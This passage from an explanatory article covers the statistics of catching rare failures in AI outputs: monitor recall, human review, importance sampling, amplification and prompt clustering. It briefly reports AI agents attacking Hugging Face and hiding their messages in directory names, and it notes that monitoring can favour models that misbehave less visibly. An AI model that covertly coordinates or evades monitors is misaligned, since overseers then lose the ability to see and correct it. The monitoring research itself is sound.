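The consequences for recall are even worse. Suppose the inspector reads all 1,090 flagged outputs, finds the 90 real failures, and then reads 1,000 unflagged outputs without finding another. The 95% upper bound on the rate of missed failures is then 0.3%, which allows for about 3,000 among the 998,910 unflagged outputs, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 3%. To show that recall is above 90%, the inspector would have to rule out ten missed failures. By the formula for a finite pile, that means reading about 259,000 unflagged outputs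 without finding a failure.

A random sample can't confirm that a monitor has high recall for a very rare failure. For known failures, developers can test recall with much less work by collecting examples and counting how many the monitor flags, as Anthropic did. If a monitor flags all of 300 varied examples, the rule of three bounds its miss rate at 1%, at least for failures that resemble the examples.

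Employee reports provide a different check on recall. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were thirty, the monitor could still be missing up to about 10% of failures, and that bound would apply only to the kinds of failure that employees notice and report.

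Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs is still worthwhile, because it can catch unforeseen faults if they are fairly common. An inspector might read 35 flagged outputs and 299 random unflagged ones. With the monitor described above, this gives a 95% chance of catching a known fault that occurs in 0.01% of outputs, and the same chance of catching an unforeseen fault that occurs in 1%. At 10,000 words per transcript, the reading takes about 232 hours, or nearly six weeks for one person. About 90% of that time goes on the unflagged outputs, so inspectors will be tempted to skip them.

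UK AISI read some transcripts by hand, but only failed attempts from ten tasks, so its sample couldn't put a statistical bound on how common each feature was across all 6,390 transcripts. UK AISI acknowledges that a better protocol could have included a sampling procedure to provide such a bound.

### Combining human and model ratings

Investigators can also have a monitor rate every output, have people rate a random subsample, and combine the two sets of ratings into one estimate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings this requires. The method corrects the monitor's ratings by the average difference between human and monitor ratings in the subsample. Because the investigator controls which outputs people rate, the estimate remains valid even if the monitor rates poorly, though it becomes less precise.

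Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the wanted precision without any help from a model. Let N be the number of model ratings, n the number of human ratings needed alongside them, and R² the squared correlation between human and model ratings. Kim's formula for the simplest case can be rearranged as

1/n* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N.

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, n is 65. More model ratings would reduce n only slightly, because n cannot fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

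Kim's design saves few human ratings when failures are rare. The monitor in the worked example has 90% recall and rarely flags a sound output, but failures are so rare that 92% of the outputs it flags are sound. R² between its flags and the truth is therefore only about 0.07, so the design would save at most about 7% of the ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a model judge at all if R² is below 0.2. An inspector who followed that advice would discard this monitor, even though it cuts the human reading from 29,956 outputs to 35.

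The two results differ because detection is easier than estimation. The inspector needs only one real case to detect a fault, and the flagged pile is a good place to look. Estimating the failure rate also requires accounting for the failures that the monitor missed, and a random subsample will hardly ever contain one. The same guide recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is reasonable for common outcomes, but 30 random outputs will almost never include a failure that occurs in 0.01% of outputs.

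Published savings from combining machine and human ratings often come from tasks where the outcome is common. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that its method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the strongest competitor, to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines. That share was 55%, and the resulting interval was ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide would be useless for estimating a failure rate of 0.01%.

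Kim also considers sampling different groups of items, or strata, at different rates. People rate fewer items where the model is reliable and more where it isn't, which saves up to 12.9% of the human ratings in Kim's examples. An inspector could treat flagged and unflagged outputs as two strata and read a much larger share of the flagged ones. This is a simple relative of importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The estimate would still depend heavily on the unflagged outputs, where one failure in a small sample would represent many others.

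### Paying people to read flagged transcripts

Even with a monitor, a large company could produce more flagged transcripts than its staff can read. *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests creating an organisation that pays people to read them. It would start with about 100 readers and a monitor that flags many transcripts so that it misses little. The post estimates that 1,000 people, at a cost of $5 million a month, could cover an entire frontier reinforcement-learning run and catch about 15 serious incidents a month.

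The post assumes that a run produces 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, each month. If the monitor flags one part in a thousand, people have to read 10 billion tokens. The post assumes that each reader can cover about a million a month and mentions a tenfold speed-up from software that helps people search transcripts. If the million already includes the speed-up, the work requires 10,000 readers and, at the same pay, would cost $50 million a month. The figure of 1,000 readers is right only if the speed-up multiplies the million, so that each person covers 10 million tokens a month.

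A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute, so a full-time reader could manage it without software. Ten million tokens would take more than 500 hours, so readers would have to skim or skip most of the text.

The estimate of 15 incidents caught a month assumes that one transcript in 10 million contains a serious incident, that the monitor flags every one, and that readers recognise 15% of those they see. At those rates, catching 15 requires 100 real incidents, or a billion transcripts. The estimate also assumes that transcripts average 10,000 tokens. If they averaged 100,000, the same total number of tokens would make up a tenth as many transcripts, and readers would catch one or two incidents a month.

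Under these assumptions, the monitor would flag a million transcripts a month, of which 100 would be real incidents. Each of the 1,000 readers would read 1,000 transcripts a month, come across a real incident about once every ten months and recognise one about every five and a half years. It's hard to see how readers would stay alert under those conditions, so the assumed 15% recognition rate may be optimistic.

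Commenters on the post raised other objections. One thought the cost estimate was too low, citing a calculation by the model Claude Opus 5 that put the true cost at least six times higher, and possibly thousands of times higher if the organisation wanted to catch a larger share of incidents. Another said outside readers would inevitably leak details of how companies train their models. A reply suggested giving each reader only redacted extracts, which would protect the company but could remove the context needed to recognise an incident.

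Critics also objected that acting on what readers find would favour models that misbehave in less visible ways. Defenders of the proposal answered that this is true of any monitoring, and that people and monitors together will find at least as much as monitors alone. This answer is sound for detection, but developers still need to be careful about how they use the findings in training.

The commenters also argued over an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One commenter said that the agents had exchanged messages by renaming directories, and that a reader without hindsight might not have thought to look there. Another replied that a monitor would probably have caught the activity if anyone had been running one. A third relayed a statement that OpenAI had not been monitoring those tests. If so, the incident mainly shows that a monitor has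 to cover all of a model's activity, and is weak evidence about whether people or machines are better at spotting such activity.

A more basic problem with the proposal is that it argues for human readers mainly because monitors will miss some of the most alarming behaviour, yet those readers would see only what a monitor had flagged. People can correct a monitor that misinterprets odd behaviour, as people at Anthropic did with the misused tool, but only if it flags the behaviour. The post mentions random sampling as a way to begin, and a later comment suggests continuing it occasionally. If 1,000 readers spent a tenth of their time on random unflagged transcripts, they would read 100,000 a month. Finding no failures would put an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of any failure they were sure to recognise, or 0.02% if they recognised only 15% of the failures they read.

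## The case for estimating rare failure rates indirectly

Reading outputs at random and screening them by machine can detect a failure only if it appears in the sample. Some researchers argue that an inspector can estimate the failure rate without waiting for that to happen. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so someone with access to those probabilities can sometimes calculate how often a failure would occur without observing one. An inspector can also sample from inputs where failures are common and correct for the uneven sampling, or measure the failure rate in a model altered to fail often and use it to estimate the original model's rate.

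These methods mostly aim to estimate the failure rate, which takes far more data than detecting a failure. The relative standard error of a rate based on k failures is about 1/√k, so an inspector needs about 100 failures to get it down to 10%. At a failure rate of 0.01%, finding that many takes about a million outputs, compared with the 29,956 needed for detection.

Developers need failure rates to tell whether a change made a failure rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a version trained further to write a more secure piece of code. Two thousand outputs from either version typically contain no failure. The rule of three then puts both failure rates below 0.15% but doesn't show which is lower. Finding that out by direct counting took a few hundred thousand outputs.

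### Importance sampling

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of inputs overall, and 1% of inputs, perhaps those in one unusual format, account for 90% of the failures. An inspector who reads 1,000 outputs at random can expect to find 0.1 failures. Reading 500 random outputs from the failure-prone 1% and 500 from the rest raises the expected number to about 4.5.

The raw share of failures in this sample, about 0.45%, far overestimates the overall rate. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each failure by its region's share of ordinary inputs divided by that region's share of the sample. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the failure-prone region and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the rest.

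| | Failure-prone 1% of inputs | Other 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Outputs read | 500 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected weighted failures | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 outputs gives the true rate of 0.01%.

The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. About 199 times in 200, the inspector sees no failure outside the failure-prone region, and the estimate is then about 0.009% on average. Otherwise, the inspector sees one such failure, which has a weight of 1.98 and adds 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is around twenty times the true rate.

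Uneven sampling helps much more with detecting this fault than with measuring its rate. The skewed sample has a 99% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 random outputs. But its estimate of the rate is only as precise as one from about 4,600 random outputs, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 99% of inputs where the inspector saw nothing.

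The inspector also has to know roughly where failures are. If the chosen 1% fails no more often than the rest, the expected number of failures in the sample is 0.1, the same as with random reading, and the estimate's variance about doubles. The estimate is still right on average, because the sample covers every kind of input.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple version of the problem. They estimated how often a given token would be a model's top prediction, using three very small models and eight kinds of random input. They chose tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would rarely have produced the token.

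Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely and then weighting the results. Another took ordinary samples of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from a text, and split each into two parts. It treated the parts as independent, recombined them into billions of synthetic samples, and counted how many would produce the token. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better than the other.

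Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't require finding a failing input. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. In principle, a model's failure rate could likewise be calculated even if no search would ever produce an example.

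*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one sample in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on for six steps, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each step needs only a moderate number of samples. The method works on activations, and its estimates are accurate only if the model it fits to those activations is accurate. Which method performs best depends on how one counts the computation used.

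### Learning where the failures are

In the worked example, the inspector already knew where to look. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) uses the cross-entropy method to learn where to look from the failures. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

Researchers tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems built from templates whose names and numbers vary. A model failed a problem if it answered several times and the majority of its answers were wrong. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

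The cross-entropy method begins by sampling every value of each variable equally often. After each round, it applies importance weights to the failures and shifts the sampling towards the values that appear in them. Kim and colleagues shift it a tenth of the way in each of ten rounds. If the juggling problem had 20 possible fractions, 2/7 would start at 5% of samples, rise to about 13% after one round and reach about 55% after ten, assuming each round accurately measured its 82% share of failures. Kim and colleagues then mix in some of the original uniform sampling so that every region can still be sampled, and use importance weights to estimate the overall rate.

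For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. That figure is for majority votes over 16 answers, and it counts each vote as one run although each requires 16. With votes over four answers, the gain on the same template was about 1.1 to 1.3. The largest gain for any other combination of model and template was 17, and several were close to 1.

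The variation occurs because voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently on particular inputs. A learned sampling scheme can target those inputs, but if failures are spread thinly over all inputs, no group of inputs is better to sample than another.

The method also uses the failures found in each round to adjust its sampling, so a round without any leaves the sampling unchanged. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a round of 500 problems has a 5% chance of containing a failure. Kim and colleagues used rounds of up to 100,000 problems and left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. Software could check all the outputs because the problems have known answers, but this is rarely possible for a model's ordinary work.

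### Sampling from an altered model

A model can also fail on a fixed prompt only once in thousands of tries, and then there is no region of inputs to concentrate on. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

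To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe version of the model. They create it by activation steering, which means adding the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples to its activations as it writes. They use the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to steer. Each answer's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original would write a harmful answer once in a billion tries and the altered model once in a million, that answer gets a weight of 0.001.

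The results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures because the reference figures come from 10,000 direct samples per request, which contain one failure on average at a rate of 0.01%.

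An estimate for one prompt may also not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An inspector who wants the failure rate across a population of prompts therefore has to estimate the rate for many individual prompts.

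Long outputs are also a problem, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 tokens, but by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, so a handful of outputs determines the whole estimate. One technique in the paper reduces this problem by using the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, so the ratios for the rest are exactly 1. This works when a failure depends on how an answer begins, as compliance with a harmful request often does, but a mistake late in an agent's transcript may not depend on the opening. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning.

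In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use transition path sampling, a method from physics that doesn't require steering the model. They used it to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The procedure cuts a story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and then keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text to a known degree. Repeating this many times, while strengthening the preference in stages, produces many very rare stories. Because the researchers know how strong the preference is at each stage, they can combine the stages to estimate how often the unmodified model would write each kind of story.

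The researchers also sampled 4.2 million stories directly, generating about as much text as the new method did. Direct sampling found few or no examples of the most difficult text, while the new method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than it could measure. Some estimates for the rarest text changed by almost their full value when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they consider these estimates probably right only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the most extreme stories also unexpectedly repeated one syllable dozens of times.

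This method works because difficulty is a matter of degree, so the procedure can move gradually from ordinary stories to hard ones. Failures such as a leaked password or a single wrong line of code have no such gradations, and Dorman and colleagues say that for these an investigator would first have to construct a smoother measure that rises as the model gets closer to failing.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

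Reichherzer and colleagues make a failure common by reversing the training that suppressed it. In their main example, the model must compare two secret codes in a fixed amount of time, because the running time of an ordinary comparison can reveal information. A failure is any output that uses the ordinary comparison, which a simple program can recognise.

The method amplifies the failure by measuring how fine-tuning changed the probability of each possible next token, then shifting the probabilities in the opposite direction, past those of the original model. An adjustable number, α, sets the size of the shift. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original is at α = 0. At higher values, the insecure comparison becomes common.

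The next step is to find a good value of α at which to measure. If α is too low, failures are still scarce, and if it's too high, nearly every output fails and the failure rate can hardly rise further. Measuring how far the text has moved from the original model's identifies a value between these extremes without anyone having to label outputs as failures. In the example, this gave α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

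The last step is to estimate the rate back at the models that people would use. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a straight line as α changes. The token probabilities of each failed output show how quickly that exact text becomes less likely as α falls, and the average over all 124 failures gives the slope of the line. With a slope of s,

estimated rate at α = (124/1,024) × e^(−s(4.5 − α)).

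If the slope s were 1.5, to take an illustrative value, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 0.003%. Small errors in the slope have large effects over such a distance, and a slope of 1.7 would cut the estimate to about a third.

In 37 of 41 tests, the indirect estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus a larger number of unlabelled outputs to choose α, and the failure rates were as low as a few in 100,000. Counting failures directly at such rates can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

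The tests also showed a weakness of importance sampling. When a failure could take several forms, the amplified model sometimes produced only some of them, and reweighting cannot account for forms missing from the sample. In one such case, importance sampling put the rate about 75 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was within a third of the direct count. Other straight-line estimates were less accurate, including one that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. The evidence covers only short pieces of code from one 8-billion-parameter model, so it's too early to say how well the method would work on long outputs from a frontier model.

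### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

A developer may also want to know what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this from the queries in a small test that came closest to causing a failure, even if none of them caused one.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. When the behaviour is writing one particular text, this is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, so researchers can calculate it for each query without waiting for the model to write the text. For example, a three-token text whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2 has an elicitation probability of 0.001.

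They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, one in a million scores −2.63 and one in 10,000 scores −2.22. They use this score because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. If the scores follow any of a broad class of distributions whose maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, then the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line among the highest scores.

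Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to the top 0.001%, read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose the line gives a probability of one in a million for the top 1% and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability then goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. If the scores follow a straight line, the magnitude shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

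| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no failure. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that fails in about 1 of every 60 answers.

To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 different requests for each of 19 pieces of hazardous information about chemicals and biological agents. They used small sets of these requests to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets, for two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned base versions. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

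Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, the figure was 72%. The average forecast error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% that missed must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Developers will usually prefer overestimates, since an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

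The forecast depends on only ten scores, so one unusual query can change it a lot. It also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful answers adapt their requests to what works.

Calculating the probability of one exact text takes little compute but misses every other way of expressing the same content. For a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but at that rate a test of 1,000 queries requires at least 100,000 answers. Angell and colleagues propose estimates that take less compute. Their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well.

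### When nobody knows what the failure is

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to specify the failure in advance and provide an automatic way to recognise it. Kim and colleagues had the correct answers, Reichherzer and colleagues had programs that could test the code, and Jones and colleagues had a list of target texts. Angell and colleagues needed a judge model and examples of unsafe behaviour for the steering. An inspector looking for an unknown bug in a training run has none of these.

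Wu and Hilton suggest that a specification can be quite general. They propose defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains any bugs. This lets the methods handle more kinds of failure, but it makes the estimate depend on the judge's mistakes. As with a monitor, false alarms can far outnumber real failures, and some faults go unflagged. Importance sampling would make the estimate more precise without correcting these errors.

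Indirect methods are most useful for rare failures that developers already know about from an earlier model, a monitor or a user's complaint. They save the most work on failures at rates of 0.01% or below, which a person reading outputs is very unlikely to find. It is also sensible for people to find a failure by reading and then write a test to measure how common it is, but failures found this way are usually common enough to measure without indirect estimation. The lowest rate that reading a hundred outputs reliably catches is about 3%, and at that rate an automatic test can collect 100 failures from about 3,300 ordinary outputs.

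Amplification may offer a better answer, because this step doesn't require defining the failure. Reichherzer and colleagues took it from earlier work by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, who used it to reveal rare, unwanted behaviour. An inspector could amplify the difference between two checkpoints and read the resulting outputs without a checklist. If this raised the rate of an unknown fault from 0.01% of outputs to 12%, the failure rate in the secret-code example, reading 24 outputs would give a 95% chance of seeing it.

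Such an increase isn't guaranteed for a bug that nobody has identified. Amplification exaggerates every difference between the checkpoints, including the intended improvements from training, and a strongly amplified model may write nonsense that neither checkpoint would. The inspector can calculate a suspicious output's probability under the ordinary model, but a low probability for that exact text doesn't rule out a more common fault of the same kind. If both checkpoints have the bug to the same degree, there is no difference in it to amplify.

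## How a bug's spread across prompts changes the sample size

A bug with a 1% failure rate might spoil 1% of the answers to every prompt, or every answer to 1% of prompts. Reading a hundred outputs is equally likely to reveal either bug if each output answers a different prompt. Importance sampling saves work only on the second bug, because the inspector can learn which prompts to concentrate on. The spread of failures also determines how much the inspector learns from reading several answers to the same prompt.

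### Splitting the failure rate in two

Let a be the share of prompts that the bug affects, and q the failure rate among answers to an affected prompt. The overall failure rate is then p = aq.

Suppose the inspector draws k prompts at random and reads m answers to each. An affected prompt gives m sound answers with probability (1 − q)^m, so a randomly drawn prompt reveals the bug with probability a[1 − (1 − q)^m]. Over k prompts,

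detection probability = 1 − {1 − a[1 − (1 − q)^m]}^k.

With one answer per prompt, this reduces to the original detection formula, and the inspector doesn't need to know a or q separately. The table compares two ways of reading 300 outputs when the overall failure rate is 1%.

| Prompts affected (a) | Failure rate within them (q) | 300 prompts, read once | 30 prompts, read ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
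| 1% | 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 2% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 95% | 87% |
| 100% | 1% | 95% | 95% |

Suppose someone reads ten answers to each of 30 prompts. If affected prompts always fail, the first answer to each prompt shows whether it is affected and the other nine add nothing, so the 300 readings are no more likely to catch the bug than 30 readings, one per prompt. If a tenth of prompts are affected and each of those fails a tenth of the time, repeating prompts reduces the effective sample size much less.

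For detecting a bug, an answer to a new prompt is always at least as useful as another answer to an old one, because each sound answer makes it less likely that the bug affects that prompt. In the third row, a prompt that has given nine sound answers has a 0.4% chance of failing on the tenth, compared with 1% for a new prompt.

Animal-disease inspectors often accept this loss because travelling to another farm costs more than testing another animal. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* describes a survey designed to detect a disease present in 5% of herds and in 30% of the animals in an affected herd. The survey tests 9 animals in each of 62 herds, or 558 in total. Testing one animal in each of 199 herds would give about the same 95% chance of detection. A new agent task can likewise cost more than another run of the same task, since it may need its own software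 environment, but a new chat prompt costs almost nothing.

Ignoring the spread can make a survey seem more sensitive than it is. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a plan to test 3,000 deer and related animals, 30 from each of up to 100 local units, and treats this total as giving a 95% chance of detecting a national rate of 0.1%. That is correct if sick animals are evenly spread. If they all live in 1% of the units and make up 10% of the animals there, the national rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of detection falls to 62%.

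### How concentrated failures are in practice

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) provide data for splitting a real failure rate. They gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They collected five answers to each prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate of unsafe answers, but they missed most of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer from Gemma 3n E4B and about half of those for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's answers were unsafe about 0.63% of the time in both the five-answer run and the other run, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290. Qwen's rate was about 7.5% in both runs, while its number of failing prompts rose from 771 to 1,554.

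For Gemma, the longer run gives a = 5.1% and an average q of about 12%. Failures were even more concentrated than these averages show. If all 290 prompts had failed 12% of the time, five answers each would have exposed about 140 of them, but the actual number was 84. An inspector who reads five of Gemma's answers to each of 60 randomly chosen prompts therefore has a 59% chance of seeing a failure. Reading one answer to each of 300 prompts raises this to 85%.

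These figures depend on an automated judge that agreed with a human on 80% of 200 checked answers, so some recorded failures are probably judging errors. A prompt with no failures in 150 answers may still fail up to 2% of the time, by the rule of three.

Reading more outputs from the same prompts becomes useful when the inspector has run out of new prompts or wants to know which prompts are unsafe. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to rank the prompts that had passed all five times by how likely they were to fail, using each prompt's wording and the results for other prompts. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's remaining failing prompts and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% expected by chance. Picking the prompts most similar to known failures did nearly as well, at 24% and 17%.

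Failures can cluster in a few prompts because a model makes the same mistake whenever a certain detail appears. One of the mathematics templates that Kim and colleagues studied gave the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water in coffee. When the ratio specified one cup, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to convert the cup into teaspoons unnecessarily. That value accounted for 86% of its failures on the template. Each failure here is a wrong majority vote over several answers, so the failures look more concentrated than they would to someone reading single answers.

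### The design effect

Statisticians use the design effect to measure how much clustering reduces an estimate's precision. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses survey statistician Leslie Kish's definition, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. A design effect of 2 means that 300 readings are as informative about the rate as 150 independent ones.

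With m readings from each cluster, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if every prompt is equally likely to fail and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. For the two-part bug above, ρ is q(1 − a)/(1 − aq), which is close to q when few prompts are affected.

If affected prompts always fail, ρ is 1. Reading ten outputs per prompt then gives a design effect of 10, so 300 outputs count as 30 independent ones. If 10% of prompts are affected and each fails a tenth of the time, ρ is 0.09, the design effect is 1.8, and 300 outputs count as 165.

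Putting the effective number of readings, 165, into the detection formula gives an 81% chance of seeing the bug, whereas the exact answer is 87%. The design effect describes variance, and Kaur warns that using the effective number this way is only a first approximation. The more careful method is to model how the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt, for instance with a beta distribution.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 outputs were equivalent to 407 independent ones. More answers to the same prompts would have helped little, because any number of answers to one prompt is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent answers, which is 3.9 here.

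The same limit applies when one model rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones on one benchmark. Running a monitor ten times on the same output will therefore probably catch few of the failures it missed the first time.

Different prompts can also form a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test that has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages of text. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%. An inspector cannot assume that a correlation measured on one set of prompts, or for one kind of failure, will hold for another.

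Someone who has found no failures can't tell from the outputs how failures cluster. A safe course is to assume the worst case, in which each prompt fails either every time or never, and count prompts instead of outputs. If k randomly chosen prompts gave only sound answers, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 3/k, however many outputs the inspector read for each prompt. Ten sound answers to each of 30 prompts give a bound of 10%, while one sound answer to each of 300 prompts gives 1%.

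Published results sometimes omit the numbers needed for this calculation. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, on 328 harmful prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts (about 1.2%) produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic didn't publish the number of harmful responses, so the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts failed once, to 1.2%, if each failed all five times.

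### Random and stratified reading

An inspector who suspects that failures gather in certain kinds of task can divide the outputs into strata, such as task types or product settings, and sample each one separately. Take 1,000 readings, 50 strata and an overall failure rate of 0.1%. Reading at random has a 63% chance of detecting the bug, wherever it is. Reading 20 outputs from each stratum can do much better or much worse:

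- If the bug spoils half the outputs in a stratum with 0.2% of the traffic, detection is almost certain, because the chance that all 20 outputs are sound is about one in a million.
- If the bug spoils 0.2% of the outputs in a stratum with half the traffic, the chance of detection is only 4%, because the inspector has read just 20 outputs from the stratum that contains all the failures.

Software testers have long argued over whether to spread tests across parts of a program's input or draw them at random. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared the two approaches in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* and found that dividing the input brought surprisingly little benefit unless testers defined the parts narrowly around failures they had reason to expect. They also distinguished looking for failures, which justifies choosing strange inputs, from building confidence in everyday performance,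 which requires inputs that resemble everyday use.

The inspector can avoid the 4% result by reading from each stratum in proportion to its traffic. The stratum with half the traffic then gets 500 readings, and the chance of detecting its 0.2% bug is 63%, the same as with random reading. The small stratum gets two readings, which give a 75% chance of detecting the bug that spoils half its outputs.

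Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report a proof that this allocation never does worse than random sampling, wherever the failures are, and that no other allocation has the same guarantee. Let w_i be the share of traffic in stratum i and p_i its failure rate. Proportional reading misses the bug with probability

(1 − p_1)^(n × w_1) × (1 − p_2)^(n × w_2) × …

This product is never larger than (1 − p)^n, the chance that random reading misses the bug, because a weighted average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the weighted average. The two are equal when every stratum has the same failure rate.

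In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a form of proportional sampling improved on random testing by 7.5% on average. Chen and colleagues don't claim that proportional sampling is the best allocation when a tester knows something about where failures are likely. Inspectors of model outputs often have some idea where to look, because new or recently changed code is an obvious place to start.

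### Dividing the readings between the two schemes

A practical compromise is to read a few outputs from every stratum and choose the rest at random from all traffic. The next table shows this approach for the two bugs above, with 1,000 outputs read in total.

| Readings per stratum | Readings at random | Half of a stratum with 0.2% of traffic | 0.2% of a stratum with half the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
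| 0 | 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 850 | 95% | 58% |
| 5 | 750 | 99% | 53% |
| 10 | 500 | 99.9% | 41% |
| 20 | 0 | over 99.99% | 4% |

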